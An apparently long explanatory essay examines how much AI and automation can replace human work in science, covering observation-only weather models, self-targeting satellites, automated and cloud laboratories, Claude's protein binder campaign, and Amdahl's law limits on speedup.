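The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, a project of the US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy, photographs the southern sky night after night. Its software issues an alert every time it detects a change (Rubin Observatory, *Alerts*). *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory launches real-time discovery machine* (Groff and Suter, 2026) announced the first alerts in February 2026. About 800,000 went out on the first public night, according to Scientific American, and each reached subscribers a couple of minutes after the telescope took the image. The observatory expects 7 million a night, or nearly 200 a second over a ten-hour night. A scheduling program picks each patch of sky to photograph, but astronomers wrote the survey plan it follows, and technicians on the mountain maintain the telescope and its camera.

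National weather services, space agencies, airports and shipping companies each operate part of the weather-observing system, and no single organisation runs all of it. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) lists the surface readings that went into a Google forecasting model: about 5,000 airport stations, about 15,000 stations in regional networks, and some 3,000 readings an hour from ships and buoys. Most of the regional stations are in Europe and North America. In the Andes, the Himalayas and some polar seas, where there are few instruments, the model's predictions were badly biased. The researchers reduced the bias by adding 2,000 artificial readings an hour, taken from conventional estimates of the weather.

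### How physics fills the gaps

A conventional forecast calculates how the atmosphere will change according to the laws of physics, so it needs a starting value for every place, including those without instruments. Data assimilation supplies these values by combining the latest readings with the previous forecast. For one temperature at one place, the combined estimate is

a = f + K(y − f), with K = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

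Here f is the forecast, y is the reading, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors. If the forecast was 12 °C with an error of 2 and a thermometer reads 15 °C with an error of 1, K is 0.8 and the estimate is 14.4 °C. Real systems do this for millions of values at once, and the physics spreads each correction to neighbouring places and to related quantities such as wind.

The result is called an analysis. A reanalysis repeats the calculation for past decades with one version of the software, which gives a complete and consistent history of the weather. The best known is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that a reanalysis uses physical relationships to fill the gaps between observations, and that a model trained on the result learns those relationships. The first successful AI weather models therefore learned partly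 from equations that people had written.

ECMWF put its AI weather model, AIFS, into daily service in February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it beats the centre's physics model for most quantities and forecast lengths. But AIFS still starts each forecast from a conventional analysis, as do most AI weather models, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). *FuXiWeather2* (2026) calls such models "reanalysis emulators".

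The raw readings are worth going back to because analyses can leave out most of them and are slow to arrive. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) states that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations. Rasp and colleagues calculate that the newest analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old, whereas satellite images are available after about an hour.

### Forecasting from the readings themselves

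Allen, Markou and colleagues, in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, describe Aardvark Weather, which needs no physics model once it is running. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns readings from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons into a map of the current atmosphere.
2. A processor moves the map forward by 24 hours, and repeats this for each further day.
3. A decoder converts the maps into temperatures and wind speeds at particular stations.

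In a test on the weather of 2018, Aardvark used about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems. It matched or beat the main American global model at most forecast lengths for seven of the eight quantities the researchers highlighted, and came close to ECMWF's model for most of them. Its grid was coarse, with points about 170 km apart at the equator. Aardvark also relied on physics indirectly through ERA5, which Allen and colleagues used to train the encoder and processor and as the truth when they measured the errors.

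Many users need to know how likely a frost or a gale is, and weather centres estimate this by running an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) adapts Aardvark to produce one. Averaging the forecasts reduced Aardvark's error by 11%, but on a measure of the whole range of predicted outcomes, the new version did 71% worse than ECMWF's ensemble one day ahead and 9 to 17% worse ten days ahead. *Huracan* (2025), from Microsoft, claims accuracy comparable with that of ECMWF's ensemble using only observations as inputs.

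ECMWF's GraphDOP leaves out reanalysis even in training. It learns to predict the next 12 hours of readings from the previous 12. No one has to label the data, because the instruments soon record the right answers. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared it with ECMWF's physics model for June 2022. GraphDOP's typical error for air temperature near the ground started at 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for the physics model, and stayed lower until the fourth day. Higher in the atmosphere outside the tropics, the two were level for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics model was better. These figures somewhat overstate GraphDOP's performance, because they cover one summer month, its errors were larger in winter, and the physics model ran at GraphDOP's resolution rather than at its own finest.

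For short forecasts, AI systems can now match physics models without using their output. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ObsCast, a regional system that uses no such output at any stage. One network learns to estimate conditions everywhere from satellites, radar and nearby stations, and is trained to match the stations' own readings. A second network learns to forecast those estimates up to 18 hours ahead. Over the United States, ObsCast had smaller errors than three physics models for most surface quantities, including at stations excluded from training. It was slightly less accurate than the best American regional model for temperature after 14 hours, and did poorly along the Canadian border, probably because it had too little information about weather arriving from the north. Its advantage in predicting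 rain lasted four to eight hours.

| System | Trained on reanalysis or other analyses? | Needs a conventional analysis to run? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | Yes | Yes | In daily service |
| WeatherNext 3 | Yes, and on raw readings | Yes, with hourly satellite images added | In daily service |
| Aardvark | Yes | No | Research |
| GraphDOP | No | No | Prototype, running daily by April 2026 |
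| ObsCast | No | No | Research |

Systems like GraphDOP and ObsCast remove much of the expert work. Scientists no longer have to write equations for the atmosphere, formulas that relate a satellite's signal to temperature, or data assimilation software. ECMWF's list of problems for its prototype shows that people still have to screen out bad readings, decide what to do when an instrument fails, and add new satellites as they come into service.

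A model can forecast weather accurately without capturing what causes it. Boucher and colleagues found that GraphDOP reproduces physical patterns that nobody programmed into it, such as the flow of air over mountains. But it has learned how weather develops without intervention. Planting a forest to bring more rain to a region would be an intervention, and the hormone studies show why past records may wrongly predict its effect.

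Researchers can, however, run observing-system experiments, in which they withhold data from one kind of instrument and see how the forecasts change. When Almeida and colleagues withheld data from an infrared sensor carried by European satellites, the part of the forecast's uncertainty that comes from the observations rose by 66 to 84% over the first four days. Withholding weather balloon data changed it by about 1%. Aardvark makes little use of balloons, but they are still useful because conventional forecasts rely on them for conditions high in the atmosphere. Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of observing system experiments*, ran such tests on both the physics model and AIFS, removing whole classes of instrument at a time. These tests can help agencies decide which sensors to pay for.

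### Instruments that choose their next measurement

Most sensors follow a fixed schedule, but a few systems use software to choose what to measure next. This is useful for satellites because clouds spoil many of their pictures. Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) told Aerospace America that Japan's GOSAT-2, which measures greenhouse gases, was for a time the only satellite publicly known to redirect itself.

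JPL has since tested a method called Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite. At an altitude of 500 km, the ground passes beneath at about 7.5 km a second. If the satellite tilts to look 45 degrees ahead, it has about 74 seconds before it is over the spot it sees, and at 50 degrees it has about 90. In the test, the satellite took a picture of the ground ahead, analysed it on board and decided where to point its instrument in less than 90 seconds, without human involvement. NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* describes using the method to avoid clouds and to catch events such as volcanic eruptions. The timing shows that the method is fast enough but doesn't measure how much it improves the pictures.

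The Rubin Observatory's survey moves on after each image, so other telescopes have to examine whatever has changed. Universe Today's *Rubin Alert Leads to First Follow-Up Observations and Detection of Four Supernovae* describes a chain of programs that filters Rubin's alerts about these changes, requests time on a network of telescopes and processes the resulting data. In the first trial on real alerts, in 2026, astronomers classified four supernovae (exploding stars). That is very few compared with the 800,000 alerts Rubin issued on the first night, and telescope time will remain scarce however well the filter works.

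Ocean gliders, unlike Argo floats, can steer. They change their buoyancy to sink and rise, and their wings turn some of that movement into forward travel. In a 2006 experiment in Monterey Bay, California, software coordinated six gliders for 24 days, spacing them out to reduce the uncertainty in a map of the water. This resembles the exploration part of Bayesian optimisation, except that a glider must travel to its next measurement. People could still change the gliders' pattern during the experiment.

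None of these systems experiments in the sense of the hormone trial, because they don't change what they observe. A satellite that turns towards a volcano, for example, does not alter the eruption. Choosing where to look can also introduce error. If a satellite avoids clouds, its archive will make a region look sunnier than it is, unless the software also records what it skipped.

### Who keeps the sensors working?

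Sensor networks automate the fourth of the seven tasks, carrying out the measurement, for longer than any laboratory described so far. People had to restock AutoDNA during its longest run, but an Argo float can repeat its cycle untouched for six years, mainly because it needs no fresh materials.

Software also does part of the fifth task. Automatic checks remove obvious errors from Argo's data within hours. Specialists then use a second, slower check to find sensors whose readings have drifted over months or years, which requires comparing them with trustworthy measurements. This second check has covered 75% of the eligible records.

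Satellites and gliders have begun to do the third task, choosing the next measurement. They choose within limits set by people, who decided what counts as an interesting event and which sensors to install. These human choices of goal and search space matter more for a network than for many laboratories, because a float deployed without an oxygen sensor will never measure oxygen, even if its software improves.

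People also build and replace nearly all the equipment. Nobody normally repairs a float at sea, so maintaining the Argo array mostly means buying new floats and finding ships to launch them. If launches stopped and the floats' ages were evenly spread, about half the array would be gone in three years.

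## Which instruments, materials and facilities still come from people?

A laboratory, unlike an Argo float, uses up material in every experiment. People make, deliver or repair almost everything it needs, and this work limits how much automation can speed up research.

### One measurement, traced backwards

In August 2026 Anthropic published results for small proteins that Claude had designed to bind to chosen target proteins. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports a binding value of 3.9 nanomolar for the best design against RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. This is the concentration at which target molecules fill half of the binding sites, so a lower number means tighter binding.

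The number came from Adaptyv Bio, a company with an automated laboratory in Lausanne, Switzerland. Its instrument shines light on a thin metal film and detects how the reflection changes when molecules attach to the film. Adaptyv fixed Claude's protein to the film and washed the target over it at five concentrations. Specialist companies build such instruments, and their engineers usually service them and supply spare parts.

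Instruments also have to be checked against known references. Adaptyv tested Claude's designs alongside proteins already known to bind, but these controls failed to form for one target, and another target had none. Controls matter because the same protein can give different readings on different occasions. Adaptyv remade the winning protein from a human design competition and measured it at 45 nanomolar on the same plate as Claude's design. Adaptyv reports 25.7 nanomolar for the competition's best result, which is apparently the same protein. Claude's design binds about 12 times as tightly as that protein by the first measurement and about 7 times as tightly by the second.

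In other fields, laboratories buy their standards from national institutes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, sells a silicon powder with a certified spacing between its atoms. Laboratories use the powder to check the angles in X-ray patterns like A-Lab's.

Adaptyv had to make the protein before measuring it. Software translated Claude's design into a DNA sequence, the laboratory assembled the DNA, and robots made the protein from it by cell-free synthesis. Ginkgo's robots used the same method for GPT-5, with ingredients that staff had prepared and loaded. The target also has to be in good condition. One of Claude's 16 targets clumped together during the tests, so the 120 designs against it gave no usable data.

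The liquids pass through disposable plastic tips into plastic plates. Factories mould both from materials that come mostly from oil and gas. The self-building laboratory in Toronto printed its own vial holder, but it did not make the printer or the plastic. Companies build the robot arms from motors, gears and sensors, many of which they buy from other companies. Builders put up the laboratory, and a power company supplies the electricity. An automated laboratory will depend on far more people than its own staff unless robots eventually run these industries too, as some forecasts suppose.

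### Breakdowns and running costs

A-Lab runs overnight without people in the room, but it stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or a starting powder runs out. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a graduate student then gets an email and a Slack message, and can log in remotely to check the cameras and try to fix the problem. Early on, the researchers had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

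Some laboratory robots fail much less often than A-Lab's. *Do Robots Dream of Electron Beams?* reports 99.96% reliability for automated experiments that use X-rays to determine the structure of proteins and other large molecules. One X-ray station at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State handled almost 13,000 samples in four months. At that reliability, about five of them would have failed. A-Lab's fault rate of about 3.9% is roughly a hundred times higher, although the two groups may not count faults in the same way. The X-ray robots repeat one job with samples in standard holders, whereas A-Lab pours, grinds and heats powders that all behave differently.

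Equipment for a biotechnology laboratory can cost more than $10 million and take months to buy and install, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, in an article promoting Emerald Cloud Lab. The laboratory must then keep paying for supplies, maintenance and instrument checks. Arias and Taylor point out in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button* that research grants may pay for an instrument but rarely for its upkeep. Staff are another continuing cost. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California needs an automation engineer and a microbiologist to run a $1 million system that studies microbes from cows.

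### Cloud laboratories

A researcher, or an AI system, can avoid these purchases by using someone else's equipment. Emerald Cloud Lab, near San Francisco, rents out its instruments over the internet. The company's *Transcend the LAB* advertises more than 200 instrument models, available 24 hours a day, all year. According to an article in The Analytical Scientist, written from the company's perspective, a cloud laboratory needs more than 150 types of instrument to cover most life sciences research.

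When a customer submits an experiment, Emerald's system checks which instruments and chemicals are available, schedules the work and uploads the results. Arias and Taylor, who used Emerald from Carnegie Mellon University, call it a hybrid model because human operators carry out the steps that machines can't, as well as the steps that connect machines that don't work together.

When the Guardian toured Emerald's laboratory through a remote-controlled robot in September 2022, a few workers were loading samples and chemicals, following instructions on screens attached to their trolleys. They also unwrapped samples that arrived by post and lifted large containers of liquid. Emerald had first employed scientists and technicians for these tasks, but they had too little creative work to do. It replaced them mostly with former Amazon workers, who earned twice their previous pay. Carnegie Mellon planned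 to run its own cloud laboratory around the clock with about six technicians.

Emerald accepts commands for manual techniques, such as weighing solids and preparing stock solutions, as well as automated ones. A customer's code looks the same whether a machine or a person does the step. An AI system could therefore run a closed loop through Emerald, with no person deciding anything between experiments, while people still carried the samples.

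Mistakes are harder to find when scientists run experiments remotely. Scientists at a bench check many things without thinking about it, such as whether a liquid looks cloudy or a pipette has drawn up air. Arias and Taylor found that remote users miss these checks unless someone builds them into the procedure, for instance by measuring the pressure in the pipette. If a result looks wrong, the cause could be the customer's design, Emerald's software, an operator or a machine. Customers often can't tell which, so they need help from Emerald's troubleshooting staff.

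### Contract laboratories

A contract laboratory sells a result rather than the use of its instruments. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Cloud Case* illustrates the difference with a customer that wanted to design its own experiments and pay only to have them run. Anthropic needed a standard test of many proteins, so it could send the designs to two contract laboratories, Adaptyv and Twist Bioscience in California.

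People chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words explaining how to run a design campaign. They also gave Claude a computing budget, approved its requests for network access and restarted crashed sessions. Claude decided where on each target a protein should bind, ran publicly available design programs and ranked 30 designs per target. People then ordered the proteins and interpreted the measurements. For one target, they also ordered 30 designs that Claude had made but not selected.

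The laboratories worked separately and did not know which version of Claude had produced which protein. Adaptyv tested designs for all 15 targets that gave usable data, and Twist tested designs for 14 of them. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares this with 10 to 15% in typical campaigns. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* cautions that Anthropic reported on its own models without outside peer review. Still, the tests by two outside laboratories make this evidence stronger than the evidence for most claims in the field.

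Claude did not use the results to design another batch. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, reached nearly 50% across 12 targets. Two outside organisations again did the tests. Adaptyv wants agents to order their own experiments and learn from each batch, and its laboratory already accepts orders directly from software.

Adaptyv estimates that a curious person could now run such a campaign from a laptop for a couple of thousand dollars. That seems low unless it assumes a much smaller campaign, because Anthropic allowed up to $10,000 for computing alone when Claude worked on a single target.

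### Shared facilities and the AI X-ray scientist

Some instruments, such as synchrotrons, are too large for any one research group to own. A synchrotron is a ring in which electrons travel at nearly the speed of light and give off X-rays as magnets bend their path. The X-rays travel down separate tunnels, called beamlines, to experiments that run at the same time. Visiting researchers apply for a limited period at a beamline, and there is rarely enough time for everyone.

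Visitors can spend much of this period preparing. A single crystal, unlike a powder, gives a particular X-ray peak only at the right angle, so someone has to turn it until the peaks appear and then work out how it is oriented. The AI X-ray scientist, a system described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2026, does this by itself at the Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource in California.

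The system uses an ordinary language model with no special training for the task. According to Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026), it sent commands to the diffractometer, the machine that holds and turns the crystal, and analysed the X-ray pattern. It then adjusted the position until it had determined the crystal's orientation. When a motor malfunctioned, it detected the problem, changed its approach and applied what it had learned to later steps.

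*AutoXRD* (2026) describes the system as focused on aligning the equipment, which is a narrower job than the system's name suggests. TMI, the materials institute at the University of Texas at Austin, calls alignment a step that has typically required human expertise. Northeastern University describes the test as the steps of a simulated experiment at a real facility, so it was closer to a rehearsal than to a research project. People gave the system broad guidance at the start. It is not clear from the announcement who mounted the crystal or stood by during the test, but the X-rays depended on an accelerator that the facility's staff build, run and repair.

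Other synchrotrons are automating similar work. In a trial at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, an AI agent found the boundary between two regions of a computer chip by using live X-ray images to decide where to scan next. Researchers set the task in plain language, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) reports. *EAA* (2026) argues that agents could take over routine jobs such as tuning the optics, freeing beamline staff for other work. Experts often build their knowledge into the software beforehand. In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (2025), agents at an X-ray beamline interpret images using instructions that experts wrote.

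The accelerator itself is riskier to hand over. *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model system that ran experiments on the accelerator at Berkeley's Advanced Light Source. The paper explains that a wrong magnet setting there could damage hardware or interrupt dozens of other groups' experiments. Berkeley Lab's *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments* notes that people can review the system's plans before the system carries them out.

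### Who is building automated laboratories now?

Several US national laboratories run automated equipment, but people still do parts of the experimental cycle. At the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, pumps and a robot arm make tiny crystals that speed up chemical reactions. *AI and Robotics Are Speeding Up Discovery* (Squires, 2026) reports that scientists set the conditions beforehand and analyse and test the product afterwards. The laboratory hopes to automate the whole cycle, and in April 2026 it won federal funding for a project that aims to produce thousands of samples a day.

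At Argonne, one set of robots prepares and tests filtering membranes, and another tests small proteins against drug-resistant microbes. Staff first rehearse each procedure with water or other harmless liquids. In an account that AZoM republished, Argonne says the whole system does not yet work faster than a human scientist. Argonne was still planning an enclosure for experiments in a vacuum.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State opened a $47 million system from Ginkgo in December 2025. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The programme's larger goal, described in AZoM's *DOE Genesis Mission Accelerates Scientific Breakthroughs Using Artificial Intelligence*, is to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities and data across the country, but that network is still under construction.

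Radical AI, a private company in New York, has a laboratory that can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). The same article names Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs as companies building similar laboratories. Lila already runs experiments. It claims to have developed an experimental cancer treatment for about 1% of what the leading effort cost, but Scientific American notes that nobody has independently confirmed this. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in the United Kingdom in 2026.

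Anthropic has its own wet laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, confirmed this to Reuters in an interview that Business Standard carried in September 2026. He said the company does some experiments itself and sends others to partners, and that using AI to automate laboratory work was in its "very early innings". An unnamed person familiar with the laboratory said Anthropic wants Claude to direct robots there with limited human help, but the company has not shown a laboratory that works this way.

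### How leftover human work limits the gain

Scientific American reports that A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. A project speeds up that much only if every part of it does. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and people must still do 5 hours of the work. Machines working 100 times faster would finish the other 95 hours of work in 57 minutes, so the whole project would take just under 6 hours, about 17 times faster than before. Even with infinitely fast machines, it would still take 5 hours, so the speedup could never exceed 20 times.

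Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law:

G = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

G is the overall gain, h is the share of the original time that does not speed up, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes. As k grows, G approaches 1/h.

| Share of time that stays the same | Gain if the rest is 10 times faster | Gain if the rest is 100 times faster | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
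| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once machines are fast, removing human work helps more than speeding them up further. If people do 5% of the work, making the machines 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster raises the overall speedup only from 16.8 to 19.6 times. Keeping the machines at 100 times faster and cutting the human share to 1% would raise it to about 50 times.

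Anthropic says that protein design has historically taken weeks or months per target, and that Claude needed one or two days. Adaptyv says the laboratory tests take a couple of weeks. If design used to take four weeks and testing two, the total fell from 42 days to 16, a speedup of about 2.6 times. Instant design would raise the speedup only to 3 times, because testing would still take two weeks.

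In a second test, Claude analysed a contract laboratory's measurements of a chemical sample in 23 minutes, while the laboratory took four days to produce its finished report. Most of that time was probably spent waiting. The laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work per spectrum for one of the two kinds of measurement, although Anthropic estimates that a chemist's full analysis takes 30 to 60 minutes. Faster analysis alone would save little time if the sample still waited in a queue.

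The National Laboratory of the Rockies cut the time for one measurement from 60–90 minutes to 0.1–0.3 seconds. (It calls this a reduction of roughly 1,000 times, but its figures imply at least 12,000.) If an experiment took eight hours, including one hour for this measurement, the change would shorten it to about seven hours, making it only 14% faster. Hellert and colleagues likewise cut the preparation time for one accelerator task about a hundredfold, but did not speed up the measurements that follow.

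The formula assumes that people and machines take turns. If a technician can load the next plates while the robots work on the last ones, the human time may not delay anything. But if A-Lab jams at 1 a.m. and the student sleeps until 8, a five-minute repair delays the work by seven hours. Hiring more technicians lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, and a night shift shortens such delays, but the repair itself still takes five minutes.

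### Waits that automation does not remove

The slow part of a project also includes waiting time, when nobody is working. Many human cells grown in laboratories divide about once a day, so growing one cell into about a million takes 20 doublings, or about 20 days. Testing whether a battery survives 1,000 charges takes 83 days if it needs an hour to charge and an hour to drain. Drug trials take longer still, because doctors have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

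Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, and that many experiments must be done in sequence because each depends on the last. A large project may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce. He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, partly because it could invent experimental methods that avoid some of this waiting.

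Running experiments in parallel can reduce the waiting. Ian Foster of Argonne points out that a person can't perform 1,000 experiments at once, but an automated laboratory might. Recursion, a drug company in Utah, can run up to 2.2 million small experiments a week on plates with 1,536 wells each. This helps when the experiments are independent, but it can't shorten a series in which each round needs the previous round's results. GPT-5's six rounds of protein experiments usually included 20 hours of incubation each, so they needed about five days of incubation regardless of how many plates ran at once.

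Choosing experiments better can make some rounds unnecessary. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences argues that intelligence, not the number of experiments, limits most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If he is right, a system that identifies the decisive experiment first would save more time than one that runs a thousand ordinary ones.

Predicting a result can also replace part of the wait for it. In 2020 Peter Attia and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had compared 224 ways of fast-charging a battery in 16 days. Testing all of them to the end would have taken more than 500 days. Their software predicted a battery's lifetime from its first 100 charging cycles, and Bayesian optimisation chose which methods to test. The software could make these predictions only because it had learned from other batteries that had already run until they failed.

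Simulation has a similar limit. Claude discarded weak designs before anyone made them, using programs that predict how proteins fit together. This probably helped, but almost three-quarters of the designs that passed still did not bind. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the final test in biology will remain real laboratory work for some time. Binding is also an early test in developing a medicine. Adaptyv lists only one earlier step, making the protein, which worked for 95% of Claude's designs. A protein that binds must then be stable enough to manufacture, work in living cells, and be safe and effective in patients.

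Adding participants to a human trial can sometimes shorten it. If a trial enrolls five times as many people, about as many heart attacks will occur in one year as would otherwise have occurred in five. But in the Women's Health Initiative, a large hormone trial, extra cases of breast cancer emerged only after several years, and more participants would not have made them appear sooner.

By Amdahl's law, the tenfold acceleration that Amodei expects is possible only if the parts that don't speed up take less than a tenth of the original time. If human trials take 6 of the 12 years needed to develop a drug, removing all the other work would only double the speed, so the trials would have to become faster too. Amodei thinks they could, since trials are slow partly because they have to detect the small benefits of drugs that barely work. He cites the Covid vaccines, which regulators authorised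 within a year. Faster trials are plausible for diseases where the benefit shows quickly, but a drug meant to delay dementia would still need years of observation unless an early measurement could predict the outcome, as the first 100 charges did for batteries.

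## Would AI systems with their own laboratories and robots still need human science?

Waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover would slow an automated laboratory down, but a slow laboratory could still work without human scientists. The argument that AI systems could one day do science independently has four premises:

1. New knowledge comes from contact with the world.
2. Machines can make that contact without human scientists.
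3. They can do so in every field that matters.
4. They can maintain and build their own equipment.

If all four conditions hold, AI systems could keep making discoveries after human research ended. Even people who expect AI to bring change slowly accept that it has to learn from the world. Machines that build their own equipment are the furthest from anything that exists today.

### What counts as needing human science?

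A machine could depend on people in at least three ways:

- It could need past human science, meaning the concepts, units, data and instrument designs that people have already produced.
- It could need continuing human research, in which people go on choosing questions, doing experiments and judging results.
- It could need human labour, such as making, carrying and mending things, whether or not the workers know any science.

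Isaac Newton used Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but Kepler died 12 years before Newton was born, so Newton needed Kepler's results but not his continued work. Newton also needed glassmakers, although they did no astronomy.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success less to individual intelligence than to cumulative culture, the know-how that each generation inherits and adds to. His examples include the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people prepared nardoo, a fern, in several steps before eating it. The explorers didn't prepare it properly, and they grew weaker despite full stomachs, and both died. An AI system with robots but no inherited science would have a similar problem, since it would first have to work out what a chemical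 element is.

Inheriting knowledge is different from depending on others to keep producing it, as another of Henrich's cases shows. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in north-west Greenland, and none of the survivors knew how to build a kayak or make a bow. They went without until the 1860s, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them. They needed someone to pass the knowledge on, but nobody had to invent anything new. An AI system that has copied the scientific literature is less exposed to this kind of loss because its files remain when people die, though it could still lose knowledge that nobody has recorded.

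Some inherited knowledge also goes out of date. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares such models with markets and bureaucracies, which condense what many people know into incomplete but useful summaries. A price is one such summary, and it soon stops being informative if people stop trading. A language model's knowledge of what people want or believe also goes out of date, unlike its knowledge of the boiling point of ethanol. To stay current on subjects like these, a machine has to keep getting information from people, though not necessarily from scientists.

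### Does new knowledge come from contact with the world?

The best-known case for AI systems learning directly from the world is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the board game Go, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). They argue that AI developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that this data can't contain discoveries nobody has made.

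Silver and Sutton also warn that a system trained on human thought inherits its mistakes. A model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by testing hypotheses against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect that machines will have to do the same.

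Their main example of an AI system going beyond its human data is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. But in mathematics a computer can check an answer without a physical experiment, so AlphaProof is better evidence that AI systems can learn from their own attempts than that they can learn from the physical world.

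New knowledge can also come from old records. King recounts how Don Swanson noticed in 1986 that one group of papers linked fish oil to changes in the blood, while another linked similar changes to Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that cuts off blood flow to the fingers. No paper had connected the oil with the syndrome, so Swanson had found a new hypothesis by reading. Testing whether fish oil helps patients still required giving it to some of them. The premise is therefore too strong, but a weaker version is hard to dispute: learning facts that don't follow from existing records requires new observations, and so does testing most new hypotheses.

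Sceptics about rapid change, such as the Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, accept this too. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan writes that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now needs to learn by doing. He concludes that progress will be slow because doing things takes time. Silver and Sutton partly agree. They suggest that the time needed for drug trials and other physical tests may naturally slow AI's improvement.

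Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to test a more extreme idea. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, describes training that uses no human data. If this works, it will show that a learner can do without human text, although people would still have built the computers and the environment in which it learned.

### Who sets the goals and the measurements?

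Silver and Sutton want to replace human judgement in training with what they call grounded rewards. Suppose an AI system writes cake recipes. An expert could score each recipe by reading it, but then the system could never learn to write a good recipe that the expert would reject. A grounded reward would come from baking the cake and asking the people who ate it how good it was. For scientific work, the reward might be the measured level of carbon dioxide in the air or the strength of a new material.

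People would still state the goal. A neural network would then choose which measurements to reward, and feedback from users would adjust that choice. Silver and Sutton give no formula, but their proposal amounts to one optimisation inside another:

π_φ = argmax_π E[Σₜ R_φ(oₜ)]

φ\* = argmax_φ E[U(π_φ)]

Here oₜ is what the system observes at time t, R_φ is the reward function with adjustable numbers φ, π is the system's way of acting, and U is the users' satisfaction. The first line finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. The second adjusts the reward function so that this behaviour satisfies the users. A system could learn from millions of observations under the first line for each piece of human feedback in the second.

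One objection is that people still do important parts of the science. They choose the goal and supply the measurements that the network selects from. For instance, people defined tensile strength as the force per unit of area that a sample can bear before it breaks, and they chose its unit and designed the test for it. Silver and Sutton suggest taking the strength from a materials simulator. That would reward a material for doing well according to existing physical theory, without testing a real sample. Real measurements can mislead too, as some of A-Lab's X-ray results did.

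The reply about goals is fairly strong. A government that pays for malaria research sets a goal but does no science itself, so a machine given its goals in the same way would depend on a patron rather than on human research. The reply works less well when people specify the goal more precisely, because they have then already done more of the research. A-Lab's builders, for example, chose the target compounds themselves.

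A machine that uses a thermometer relies on past human science, but it doesn't need anyone to continue that science. It faces a harder problem when it has to measure something for which no trusted instrument exists. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how the French physicist Victor Regnault solved this problem in the 1840s, when he wanted to know which thermometers to trust at high temperatures but had no correct one to compare them with. He built several of each type and checked whether they agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he trusted the air thermometers.

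A robot could carry out Regnault's comparison today. It would be harder for a machine to think of the test, or to form an idea like temperature. King describes AM and EURISKO, programs from the 1970s and 1980s that were designed to invent concepts. He thinks no one has yet worked out how a machine can form concepts that its designers did not specify. A system without this ability could make many discoveries with the concepts it was given, but would probably get stuck where a field needed new ones.

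### Skills that nobody wrote down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't put into words. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he used the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by turning towards the side on which the bicycle is falling. The curve needed to balance a lean of angle θ at speed v is

1/r = g tan θ / v²

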